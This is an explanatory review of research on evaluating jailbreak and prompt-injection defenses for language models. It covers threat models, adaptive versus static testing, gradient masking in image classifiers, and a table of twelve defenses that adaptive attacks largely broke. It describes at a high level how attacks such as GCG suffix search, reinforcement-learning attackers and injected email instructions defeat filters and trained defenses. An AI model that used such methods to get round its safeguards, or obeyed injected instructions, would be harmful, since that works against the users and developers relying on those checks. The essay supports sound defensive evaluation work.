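# Incentives and Standards of Evidence in Research on Jailbreak Defenses

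## What a jailbreak defense paper claims

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are stories or role-plays written by people, some put the request in a cipher or a rarely used language, and some are strings of gibberish found by automated search. A jailbreak defense is any change to a model, its prompt or the system around it that is meant to make jailbreaks fail.

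The literature on jailbreaks is large. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 studies of attacks, defenses and ways of testing them in their survey *SoK*, and have since extended the collection to May 2026. Researchers who propose a defense almost always claim that attacks that used to work now mostly fail, and that the model still serves ordinary users. Many such claims have not lasted. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defenses, most of them originally published with attack success rates near zero. The original figures may have been accurate for the tests that produced them, so a reader needs to know how a defense was tested to judge its figure.

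### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a procedure. An attacker takes a harmful request P that the model refuses, rewrites it as T(P), sends that to the model and receives a response R. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether R fulfills P. The judge compares R with P rather than T(P) because the rewriting may have made the attacker's aim unrecognizable. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test for which the attack obtained the forbidden result.

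In a prompt injection, a third party makes a model act against its user's wishes by hiding an instruction in material the model reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize the day's email, and one of the emails might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Nasr and colleagues list the typical damage from prompt injections as leaked private data, deleted files or unauthorized emails.

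Jailbreaks and prompt injection have the same underlying cause. The developer's instructions, the user's message and any attached document all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), with no separate channel for commands, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes. In both cases, the attacker looks for text that pushes the model toward an output that somebody wanted to rule out. A search program built for one attack also works for the other once its goal is changed, and Nasr and colleagues used the same reinforcement-learning attack on defenses against both. Some researchers use one name for both; Bayoumi and colleagues call a jailbreak "direct" prompt injection.

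Defenses transfer less well than attacks from prompt injection to jailbreaks. Many prompt injection defenses mark off the untrusted document and tell the model to treat it as data, but a jailbreak has no such document because the user's entire message is the attack. When Bayoumi and colleagues tried one defense borrowed from prompt injection, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 12.3% on Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 34.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Evidence from prompt injection is therefore useful for thinking about jailbreaks, as long as one distinguishes between the two.

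### Four families of defense

Nasr and colleagues sort the defenses they attacked into four families.

The defense that takes the least computation to run is an added prompt. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) proposed Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), in which the developer attaches a fixed string of tokens to every user's message, where the user cannot change it. To find the string, a program repeatedly picks the most effective of a set of known jailbreaks against the model with the current string, then swaps tokens in the string to make a refusal more probable. The finished string adds almost no computation. Zhou and colleagues reported that it cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 6% on GPT-4 and to 0% on Llama-2.

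A developer can also train the model against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, a defense of this kind, trains the model on adversarial examples generated by handwritten rules and automated search. The aim is for the model to also resist attacks that weren't in its training data. This training adds little or no computation per request afterwards, but it requires access to the model's weights, and, as Xu and colleagues point out, developers must repeat it for every model.

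Filters screen text without changing the model. For instance, PromptGuard is a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. If it flags a text, the system sends back a stock refusal. Other filters read the model's answer before the user sees it. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call such filters guardrails in *SoK*. They count an attack as successful only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model produces the harmful content. They also measure the share of harmless requests the filter blocks, the delay it adds, and the graphics processor memory it uses.

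The last family relies on a secret that the attacker does not know. Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses of this kind, both against prompt injection. One of them, Data Sentinel, gives a detector model a suspicious document along with an order to repeat a secret key and ignore everything in the document. If the model repeats the key, the document presumably contained no instruction strong enough to override that order. Otherwise, the system flags the document.

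These families do not cover every defense. Some defenses alter the model's internal computation while it generates an answer, and many combine families. Bayoumi and colleagues, for example, add a prompt to the model's input and a check on its answers.

### What the attacker knows and can do

No defense stops every attacker, so a claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Bayoumi and colleagues give a clear one, in which the attacker is the user, wants one harmful behavior from a fixed list, can send prompts and read replies, and knows nothing about the defense beyond what the replies reveal. Zhou and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who can try jailbreaks until one works and is limited only by the length of the input and the parts of the prompt that users cannot edit. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who retrain the model or write the opening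 words of its reply. In practice, a defense may still face attackers that its threat model excludes.

A defense paper's claim depends heavily on how much access it assumes the attacker has. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. One with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. Some services fall in between because they also reveal the probabilities of the tokens they produce. White-box access is normal for a model whose weights anyone can download, but it is a worst-case assumption for a model that runs only on its owner's servers.

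Many defense papers feature the same white-box attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to choose replacements for those tokens, step by step, until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Strings found on one model sometimes work on others whose internals the attacker cannot see. In the paper, transferred strings succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 2.1% of requests to Claude.

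Defense papers mostly run GCG without adjusting it to the defense under test. GCG also takes a lot of compute. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each in a standard run, or about 256,000 queries to tune a 20-token suffix.

The query budget, the number of attempts an attacker may make in a test, can greatly affect the results. Bayoumi and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on the undefended Qwen model. A single ready-made prompt per request succeeded on 33 of them. An attacking model that had ten attempts per request and revised after each failure succeeded on 72. Another attacker with ten attempts, which never saw a reply and learned only that each attempt had failed, succeeded on 70, so nearly all of the gain came from trying again. Repeated attempts also help against defended models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, against one filter protecting the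 open model Vicuna, an attack named SeqBreak has a success rate of 35% with a single attempt and 97% with the full budget.

### Inside a typical paper

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual pattern closely enough to serve as an example. Its defense is one of those that act inside the model. As the model writes, a monitor measures how widely the model's attention spreads over the preceding text and compares this with the spread while it was reading the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse for several tokens, the system reduces the contribution of one of the model's layers, or reverses it in strong cases. The defense requires no extra training or second model.

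Dang and colleagues tested TERM on three open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. As baselines, they ran each model with no defense and with seven earlier defenses. They chose seven published attacks, including GCG, a cipher attack, a role-play attack and a translation attack, and used the same attack prompts against every defense on a given model. This makes the comparison between defenses fair, but it also makes the evaluation static, since nobody searched for prompts that would beat TERM in particular. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the judge.

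Then there is the question of whether harmless requests still work. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the standard side effect of a defense; as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe, a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe and of no use. Dang and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Averaged over the seven attacks and the two sets of questions, the results look like this:

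| Target model | ASR, no defense | ASR, best earlier defense | ASR, TERM | Over-refusal, no defense | Over-refusal, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% | 14.1% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

A separate test of general usefulness compared each defended model's answers to everyday instructions with those of the same model without the defense. The defended models won between 48.8% and 51.9% of the comparisons, so the defense caused no visible loss of usefulness on this test.

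These results are strong on their own terms, but the averages cover very different cases. The cipher attack succeeded every time against all three undefended models and almost never against TERM. GCG succeeded on only 10% of requests against undefended Gemma and 8% with TERM in place, so in that pairing there was little attack success for TERM to reduce. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defense, to future work.

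### An invented result and the choices behind it

Suppose a paper reports that a new defense lowers the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests from 60% to 2%, but raises the refusal rate on 200 harmless requests from 3% to 9%. The attacker now gets 2 forbidden answers instead of 60, and the model refuses 18 harmless requests instead of 6.

The same result can be reported as different headline numbers. If a defense lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 60% to 2%, Dang and colleagues would report a "defense success rate" of 98%, the share of attacks that fail. Xu and colleagues use the same name for the relative fall in ASR, (60 − 2)/60, or 96.7%. Hong and colleagues would report a gain of 58 percentage points. None of the three figures measures how the defense affects harmless requests.

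Hong and colleagues argue that an attack success rate (ASR) describes a specific combination of model, attack, defense, request sample and judge, and that two results are directly comparable only if all of these match, including their settings. For the invented paper, the choices would be roughly as follows.

- The authors picked a model that gives in to 60% of attacks when undefended. A sturdier model would have left less room for improvement.
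- They picked the 100 requests. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped two popular collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, because their undefended models already refused nearly everything in them (ASR was 0.7% and 2.2%). Small samples are common, too: *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) uses 50 requests. With 2 successes in 100, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%.
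- They picked the attack and its settings. Some attacks use a helper model to write the prompts, and by changing only the helper, Hong and colleagues moved the ASR of one such attack on the same target from 27% to 61%.
- They allowed one attempt per request. If every request had an independent 2% chance of success at each attempt, ten attempts would give an ASR of 18% and a hundred would give 87%. Real requests differ from one another and real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough indication of how fast the number can move.
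- They picked the judge. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) relies on a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts an attack as successful if none of them appears in the answer. By that rule, useless babble is a success for the attacker, and an apology followed by full instructions is a failure.
- They picked the harmless requests. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), RPO led to refusals of under 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks, and yet raised refusals on XSTest by 16 points. Either number could stand in an abstract as the cost of the defense.
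- They counted refusals and nothing else. A defense can also spoil answers without refusing. Hong and colleagues tested one that rewrites prompts before the model sees them: on multiple-choice questions the refusal rate rose by about 5 points, while accuracy fell by 78.5.

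## Testing a defense against attackers who know how it works

The 2% in that invented paper describes only the attacks its authors ran. An attacker who reads the paper can learn how the defense works and try a different attack, so the figure will hold only if the authors had already searched hard for such attacks.

### Static, generic and adaptive tests

A static evaluation tests a defense against a fixed set of attacks that existed before the defense did. In a generic attack, researchers run a published attack algorithm against a defense without adjusting the algorithm. In an adaptive attack, somebody who knows how the defense works designs or adjusts the attack to defeat it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the adaptive attacker starts once the defense is completely specified, and that only the threat model limits what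 the attacker may do. If the developers patch the defense afterwards, somebody has to attack the new version.

A standard rule in computer security is to assume that the attacker knows the system's design. It is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after the cryptographer who stated it in 1883, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies it to machine learning. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, but the secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet these conditions, but a single random vector that the system adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

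Attackers can read the design of a published defense, so it is safe to assume they know it. Keeping the design secret may not help much anyway. MELON, a defense against prompt injection, reruns the model with a dummy request that attackers supposedly don't know. An automated search by Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time when given no information about the defense and 95% of the time when given full information.

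GCG, the white-box suffix search, is harder to classify than a fixed list of prompts because it computes a new suffix against each model it is run on. It is still a generic attack when run unchanged, because its objective is only to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. If the defense is a filter that reads the finished answer, GCG can reach that objective every time while the filter blocks every answer.

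If a researcher rewrites the objective so that it also rewards getting past the filter, the same algorithm becomes an adaptive attack. The adjustment can be small. As *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts, Schwinn and Geisler took the attack from the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers, made three modifications, and reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) on both released models. (That attack changes the numbers that represent words inside the model, so it requires the weights and nobody could type it into a chatbot.)

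Researchers use "adaptive" most loosely for algorithms that learn from the model's replies. *SelfGrader* (2026) counts two published algorithms, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer, as adaptive because they generate new prompts from the target's feedback. Bayoumi and colleagues use the word for their ten-attempt attacker, although nobody tells it which defense it faces. All of these attacks are generic by the definition above, but they are still much stronger than a fixed list. Even without seeing any replies, Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker beat their strongest defense on 41 of 100 requests. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that stopped a fixed attack nearly every time failed in about a third of episodes against such algorithms.

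Automatic attack suites are also generic, because they run the same way on every defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked defenses by hand. AutoAttack, an automatic suite for image classifiers, was run on four of the same defenses. On two of the four, it succeeded only partly, while the handmade attacks broke the defense completely.

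A skilled person can mount an adaptive attack without any code, by using knowledge of how the defense works to type chat prompts meant to get around it. If the same person pastes in old jailbreaks from a web forum, that is a static test.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Suppose the threat model permits a set *A* of attacks. For an attack *a* and a harmful request *x*, let *s*(*a*, *x*) be 1 if the attack obtains the forbidden result and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who may use anything in *A* succeeds on a request whenever at least one attack works, so the true failure rate of the defense is

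*V*(*A*) = average over *x* of [ max over *a* in *A* of *s*(*a*, *x*) ].

Researchers can run only a subset *T* of these attacks. Adding an attack to *T* can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse, so *V*(*T*) ≤ *V*(*A*) for every *T*. The measured figure is therefore a lower bound on the true one if the judge makes no mistakes and both figures cover the same requests.

*V*(*A*) is at least as high as the ASR of the best single attack and can be much higher. Two attacks that each succeed on 30% of requests together succeed on 60% if they succeed on different requests. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend picking the best attack for each input before averaging.

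A larger test set does not close the gap between measured and true risk. In ordinary machine learning, the error on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the true error, so more data brings it closer to the truth. But in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) show that the error under one particular attack is biased downward. They call the difference between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and it can be very large. One image defense kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its developers had used, but 0% under the attack Uesato and colleagues used. Testing ten thousand requests with the same five attacks would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

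In another invented case, developers collect a thousand known jailbreaks, train a filter on 900 of them, and test it on 100 harmful requests using the rest. Two requests get through, so the developers report a 2% attack success rate. The model behind the filter is as easy to jailbreak as before. An attacker who knows about the filter then writes prompts in a style missing from the collection. Suppose each prompt gets past the filter 70% of the time, and the model then complies half the time. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.35, so at least one of three independent attempts succeeds on 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, of the requests. Both rates are correct, but holding back part of the collection didn't reveal the weakness because the jailbreaks in the test resembled the ones in training.

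Real defenses have had weaknesses like this. The first version of Bayoumi and colleagues' defense used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier judged 116 of 300 harmful requests safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on that version. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against a prompt injection defense to 96%, from a reported 2% on a static benchmark.

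Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that for any given attack, one can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. In the extreme case, a filter that blocked only the benchmark's own prompts would reduce the measured attack success rate to 0% without stopping any other attack.

Lower bounds also can't rank defenses. If one defense fails on at least 2% of requests and another on at least 10%, the first may still be worse. Bayoumi and colleagues found that the ranking of two defenses reversed on one model when they moved from a single fixed prompt to ten attempts. For prompt injection, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some of the defenses with the lowest attack success rates under static attacks reached rates of up to 50% under adaptive attacks.

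### Image classifiers and gradient masking

Most of this reasoning comes from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually make one by using the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and repeating this many times. Researchers report the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, so here a high number is good for the defense.

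Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defense papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine argued, without a mathematical proof, that their defenses were robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues kept to each paper's threat model and broke six defenses completely and one partly. All seven relied on gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail without making the model more robust.

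Tramèr and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen. If an undefended classifier's final scores are rounded to very fine steps, the gradient becomes zero or undefined everywhere, so an attack that follows it makes no progress. But every earlier adversarial example still exists, and an attacker can find it by changing the image slightly and watching how the scores change.

The seven broken defenses masked gradients in less obvious ways.

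- Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of on/off switches, which have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forward but substituted a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Combined with adversarial training (training on attacked images), the defense had kept 80% accuracy under its authors' own attack. It kept 30% under the new one, less than adversarial training achieves alone.
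- Another defense randomly resized and padded each image, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. Its authors had considered an attack over many draws and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.
- PixelDefend cleans up an image with a second neural network before classifying it. This makes the whole computation so long that gradients vanish on the way back through it. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as though the cleaning step left the image unchanged, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

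The defenses in two of the nine papers withstood attack. Both used adversarial training, and both papers made fairly modest claims. The better defense, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on small photographs. It generates attacks against the current model during training, so it doesn't depend on a fixed collection of them.

Five checks can often detect gradient masking. An attack with full access to the model should do better than one without it, and many small steps should do better than one big step. Random guessing shouldn't find failures that a gradient-based attack misses. Allowing larger changes to the image should help the attacker, and allowing unlimited changes should raise the success rate to 100%. If any check fails, the attack is probably not working properly. Researchers then began to treat passing all five as proof that a defense did not mask gradients, but *Gradient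 Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defenses that mask gradients pass every check.

### Why attempting an adaptive attack was not enough

Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, told a security conference that by August 2019 researchers had written several hundred papers proposing defenses for classifiers, and that others had quickly broken most of the defenses. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

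*Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) describes attacks on 13 defenses from recent machine learning conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas. The attacks circumvented all 13, although ten of the papers had already attempted adaptive attacks. Authors from 12 of the 13 papers replied and confirmed that the new results were accurate. The attacks required no new techniques. The original authors had the same tools but had used them badly, in several different ways.

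Some defense papers had copied an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others stopped their attacks too early. *k*-Winners Take All, a defense designed to destroy gradients, was tested with attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the classifier's error near ordinary images and found many tiny plateaus, where the gradient doesn't show how the error changes beyond the edge. They instead averaged over 20,000 small random changes to the image at each step, which reduced accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

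A subtler mistake was to optimize the attack for the wrong goal. The defense called asymmetrical adversarial training has one detector per class, and it rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class does not recognize it as a member of that class. Its developers tested it with an attack that tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once. Fooling one would have been enough, so the attack wasted most of the small change it could make to the image. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, and accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. They had expected the defense to survive because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

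One paper's adaptive attack was too complex. It tried to optimize four objectives at once, and its code left out a standard step of the algorithm. A much simpler replacement attack started with an image that the model misclassified with high confidence, then moved it back toward the original until the detector accepted it. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% with no detections.

| Defense | Re-examined in | Accuracy under the authors' attacks | Accuracy under later attacks |
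|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| *k*-Winners Take All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, first version | 2020 | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

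The rows come from different image collections and attack limits, so they show how far each claim fell but don't rank the defenses. Tramèr and colleagues also avoid calling the underlying ideas worthless, and the last row suggests why. Carlini worried that the defenses were failing in the same way as before. Several papers had argued at length that broken gradients did not explain their results, and all of them were wrong about this.

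### Why language models are harder to test

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) warned that research on language models might repeat this pattern of faulty evaluations. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues judged adaptive testing of language model defenses to be worse than adaptive testing of classifiers had been a decade earlier. This is partly because adaptive testing has become harder.

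Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word slightly and see whether the error rises, as they could with the brightness of a pixel. They have to search through combinations of tokens, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Gradients give only a rough idea of which replacement might help, and Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random.

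As *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out, automated attacks typically have success rates well below 100% even on undefended models. When such an attack fails against a defended model, researchers can't tell whether the defense stopped it or the attack's search was poor. Gradient masking created the same ambiguity for image models, but with language models it exists before anyone adds a defense.

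The objective is also vague. "Give a harmful answer" is hard to write as a formula, unlike "misclassify this image," so GCG and its relatives optimize for an agreeable opening instead. A model can begin that way and then produce nothing useful. Attacks that use a second language model to write the prompts can also drift from the intended objective. Bayoumi and colleagues had to instruct their attacking model not to soften its goal, because it would otherwise turn a request to argue for a position into a request to rebut it, and the target model would comply.

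Jailbreaks also have no natural limit on how far the attacker can change the input. Image researchers usually forbid the attacker to change any pixel by more than a small amount, such as 8 parts in 255. This rule makes sense because the right label depends on the image. If the attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has not been fooled. Instructions for a weapon, however, are forbidden whatever the prompt looked like, so the attacker may write a novel, switch languages or spread the request over twenty messages.

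With no limit on how an attacker can change the input, it is hard to say what a complete test would cover. Some of the attacks it would include are silly. Rando and colleagues note, for example, that one can get harmful text out of a model by supplying the text and asking the model to repeat it. Testers also lose a way to check that the attack itself works. An image attack that fails even with unlimited changes to the image must be faulty, but no setting guarantees that a text attack will succeed.

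People are often better than algorithms at finding attacks on language models, whereas with images a few lines of code found adversarial examples far more reliably than any human could. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with over 500 participants, who collectively succeeded on every one of a selected set of prompt injection scenarios, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the humans somewhat, since it sets hundreds of people against one program, but anyone who had tested only with the program would have missed almost a third of the failures. Human testing is expensive, and it is hard for another team to repeat because the result depends on who takes part.

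### Objections to the standard

Even the best adaptive test can't prove that a defense is robust, because robustness means that no attack works, and an experiment can only fail to find one that does. Nasr and colleagues think support for a defense should come from evaluators trying as hard as possible to break it and failing. Most empirical claims are supported this way, and it makes the amount of effort part of the evidence. A failed attempt by people who understood the defense and spent weeks on it is stronger evidence than a failed run of GCG.

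Some defenses come with mathematical guarantees, but these hold only under limited conditions. For images, Carlini and colleagues note, the proofs generally cover only a specific set of examples. For jailbreaks, they depend on assumptions about what an attack looks like. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. Its guarantee holds if a few changed characters are enough to break the jailbreak, which is roughly true of GCG's gibberish suffixes but not of a role-play story, which still makes sense with typos in it. When Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried fluent jailbreaks of this kind in *Breaking the Assumptions*, changing characters at random raised the attack success rate. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to those attacks, and researchers had to run them to find out how much that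 matters.

A more practical complaint is that an author can always be told to try one more adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues seem to accept this when they ask authors to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, since no author can be that thorough.

Tramèr and colleagues do, however, give an example of deciding when to stop attacking. After cutting the accuracy of the two versions of asymmetrical adversarial training to 11% and 37%, they explained why they did not expect to get much lower. The defense was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. Their attacks were also simple, which made errors less likely. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Readers can check this judgment. A plateau is less reassuring for language models, because an automated text search may stall when a person could still find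 a successful attack. Researchers can at least report what they tried, how long they spent, and whether the attack's success rate was still rising when they stopped.

Athalye and colleagues defend granting the attacker unlimited computing power, arguing that a defense that falls after ten seconds is no more robust than one that falls after one. Nasr and colleagues accept that the computation needed to break a system can protect it, as it does in cryptography, but only if it is more than anyone can muster. A defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented graphics processors doesn't meet that standard.

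This answers the objection for computation on the attacker's own machines. It is less convincing for queries to a model that runs on someone else's servers, because the owner can count them, slow them down and close accounts. A limit on queries is a normal part of a threat model, and Carlini and colleagues list it as one. But the limit should be one that a deployer could enforce. Even then, it doesn't stop an attacker from searching for a jailbreak on an open model and sending only the finished prompt.

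The last objection is that many real attackers don't adapt. They copy a prompt from the internet and move on if it fails, so a defense that stops known prompts may be useful even if an expert could break it. How real attackers behave is a question for deployers, but the objection has some force. Still, a static test can show only that a defense blocks a particular set of known attacks, not that it makes a model robust, which is what papers usually want to claim. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to attackers who are unaware of the defense as the bare minimum.

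A defense can fail even against an attacker who doesn't adapt. Pratap and colleagues deliberately limited their test to such an attacker, running 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources against six defenses on six open models. One defense, a filter that flags statistically odd text, caught none of the prompts in 3,000 trials. People also keep inventing prompts that others then copy, so a defense that stops today's collection will have to face the next one too. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested but still consider filters worth deploying against unsophisticated attackers.

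## How often reported gains survive later attacks

Researchers have re-tested some published defenses with stronger attacks, and the defenses have mostly done badly. Calculating a survival rate from these results requires a definition of survival and some idea of how researchers chose which defenses to re-test.

### What counts as survival

Suppose an attack succeeds on a share *u* of requests to the undefended model and a share *d* of the same requests to the defended one, with the same judge and query budget. The defense then stops a share 1 − *d*/*u* of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The reported gain survives to the extent that this share, when measured with a later attack, comes close to the value in the original paper.

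PIGuard, a filter against prompt injection, shows why *u* matters. When Nasr and colleagues tested it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 30% to 0% and that of an adaptive attack from 100% to 71%. The two drops are nearly equal in percentage points, but the filter stopped all of the fixed attacks that would have worked and only 29% of the adaptive ones.

With this measure, one can sort published defenses by what happened to them later.

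- In a full break, the later attack works about as well against the defended model as against the undefended one.
- In a partial break, the defense still stops some attacks, but a smaller share than its paper reported. PIGuard had a partial break.
- Sometimes the gain lasts only as a higher cost to the attacker, who still succeeds but needs more queries, computation or skill. PIGuard had some of this effect too: the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 to 46.
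- Many defenses have never been through a re-test, which is no evidence that they work. A failed attempt to set up a re-test belongs here as well. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes a case: *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) covers several published defenses with attacks fitted to each, except for one defense that its authors could not attack adaptively within their budget.

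Each verdict applies to only one threat model. An attacker who has the model's weights may completely break a defense that stops one who can only chat with the model. Many re-tests report *d* without *u*, so a result like 50% could mean a full break or a partial one.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues released their attacks on 12 defenses in October 2025 and presented them at USENIX Security 2026, a major computer security conference. They used four kinds of attacker, each of which repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results, and revises the most promising inputs.

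They ran the gradient attack, GCG, only against the added-prompt defense RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker was a language model without safety training. It had five tries per session and received the defended system's reply and a score after each one. It ran 32 sessions per request, and training adjusted its weights to make high-scoring inputs more likely. The search attack kept a pool of past attempts. One language model rewrote the better ones, another graded the results from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after 800 queries. The human attackers were the contest's roughly 500 participants, who competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it handled their text.

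For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, so no defense faced all four. They checked by hand that the successes did not just exploit the scoring. They tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers as jailbreak defenses, using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They tested the other ten against prompt injections, and for eight of those defenses they used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an assistant handles email, chat and travel bookings.

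The third column of the table below gives the original papers' figures for RPO, Circuit Breakers, Data Sentinel and MetaSecAlign. For the other AgentDojo defenses, it gives the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attack. Those rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro unless they name another model.

| Defense | Tested against | Original or static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | jailbreaks | 0% on Llama-2, 6% on GPT-4 | 98% |
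| Circuit Breakers | jailbreaks | 3.8% on Llama-3, 9.8% on Mistral | 100% |
| StruQ | prompt injection | – | 100% |
| Data Sentinel | prompt injection | near 0% | over 80% |
| MetaSecAlign | prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| MELON, on Llama-3.3-70B | prompt injection | 23% | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |
| Spotlighting | prompt injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompt injection | 21% | 95% |
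| PromptGuard | prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | prompt injection | 0% | 71% |
| *No defense* | prompt injection | 30% | 100% |

(The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's, and it was about as high without the defense.)

The last row affects how to read some of the others. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text with special tokens, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted document. Nasr and colleagues mention static success rates as low as 1% for these two, but that figure comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections that already had a static rate of 5% alone. On Gemini, Spotlighting and Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google, each lowered the static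 rate only from 30% to 28%, so later attacks had almost no gain to erase on this benchmark. The rise in attack success from near zero to near 100% describes RPO, Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign much better.

PIGuard held up best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard's remaining robustness would last if someone tuned the filter to raise fewer false alarms.

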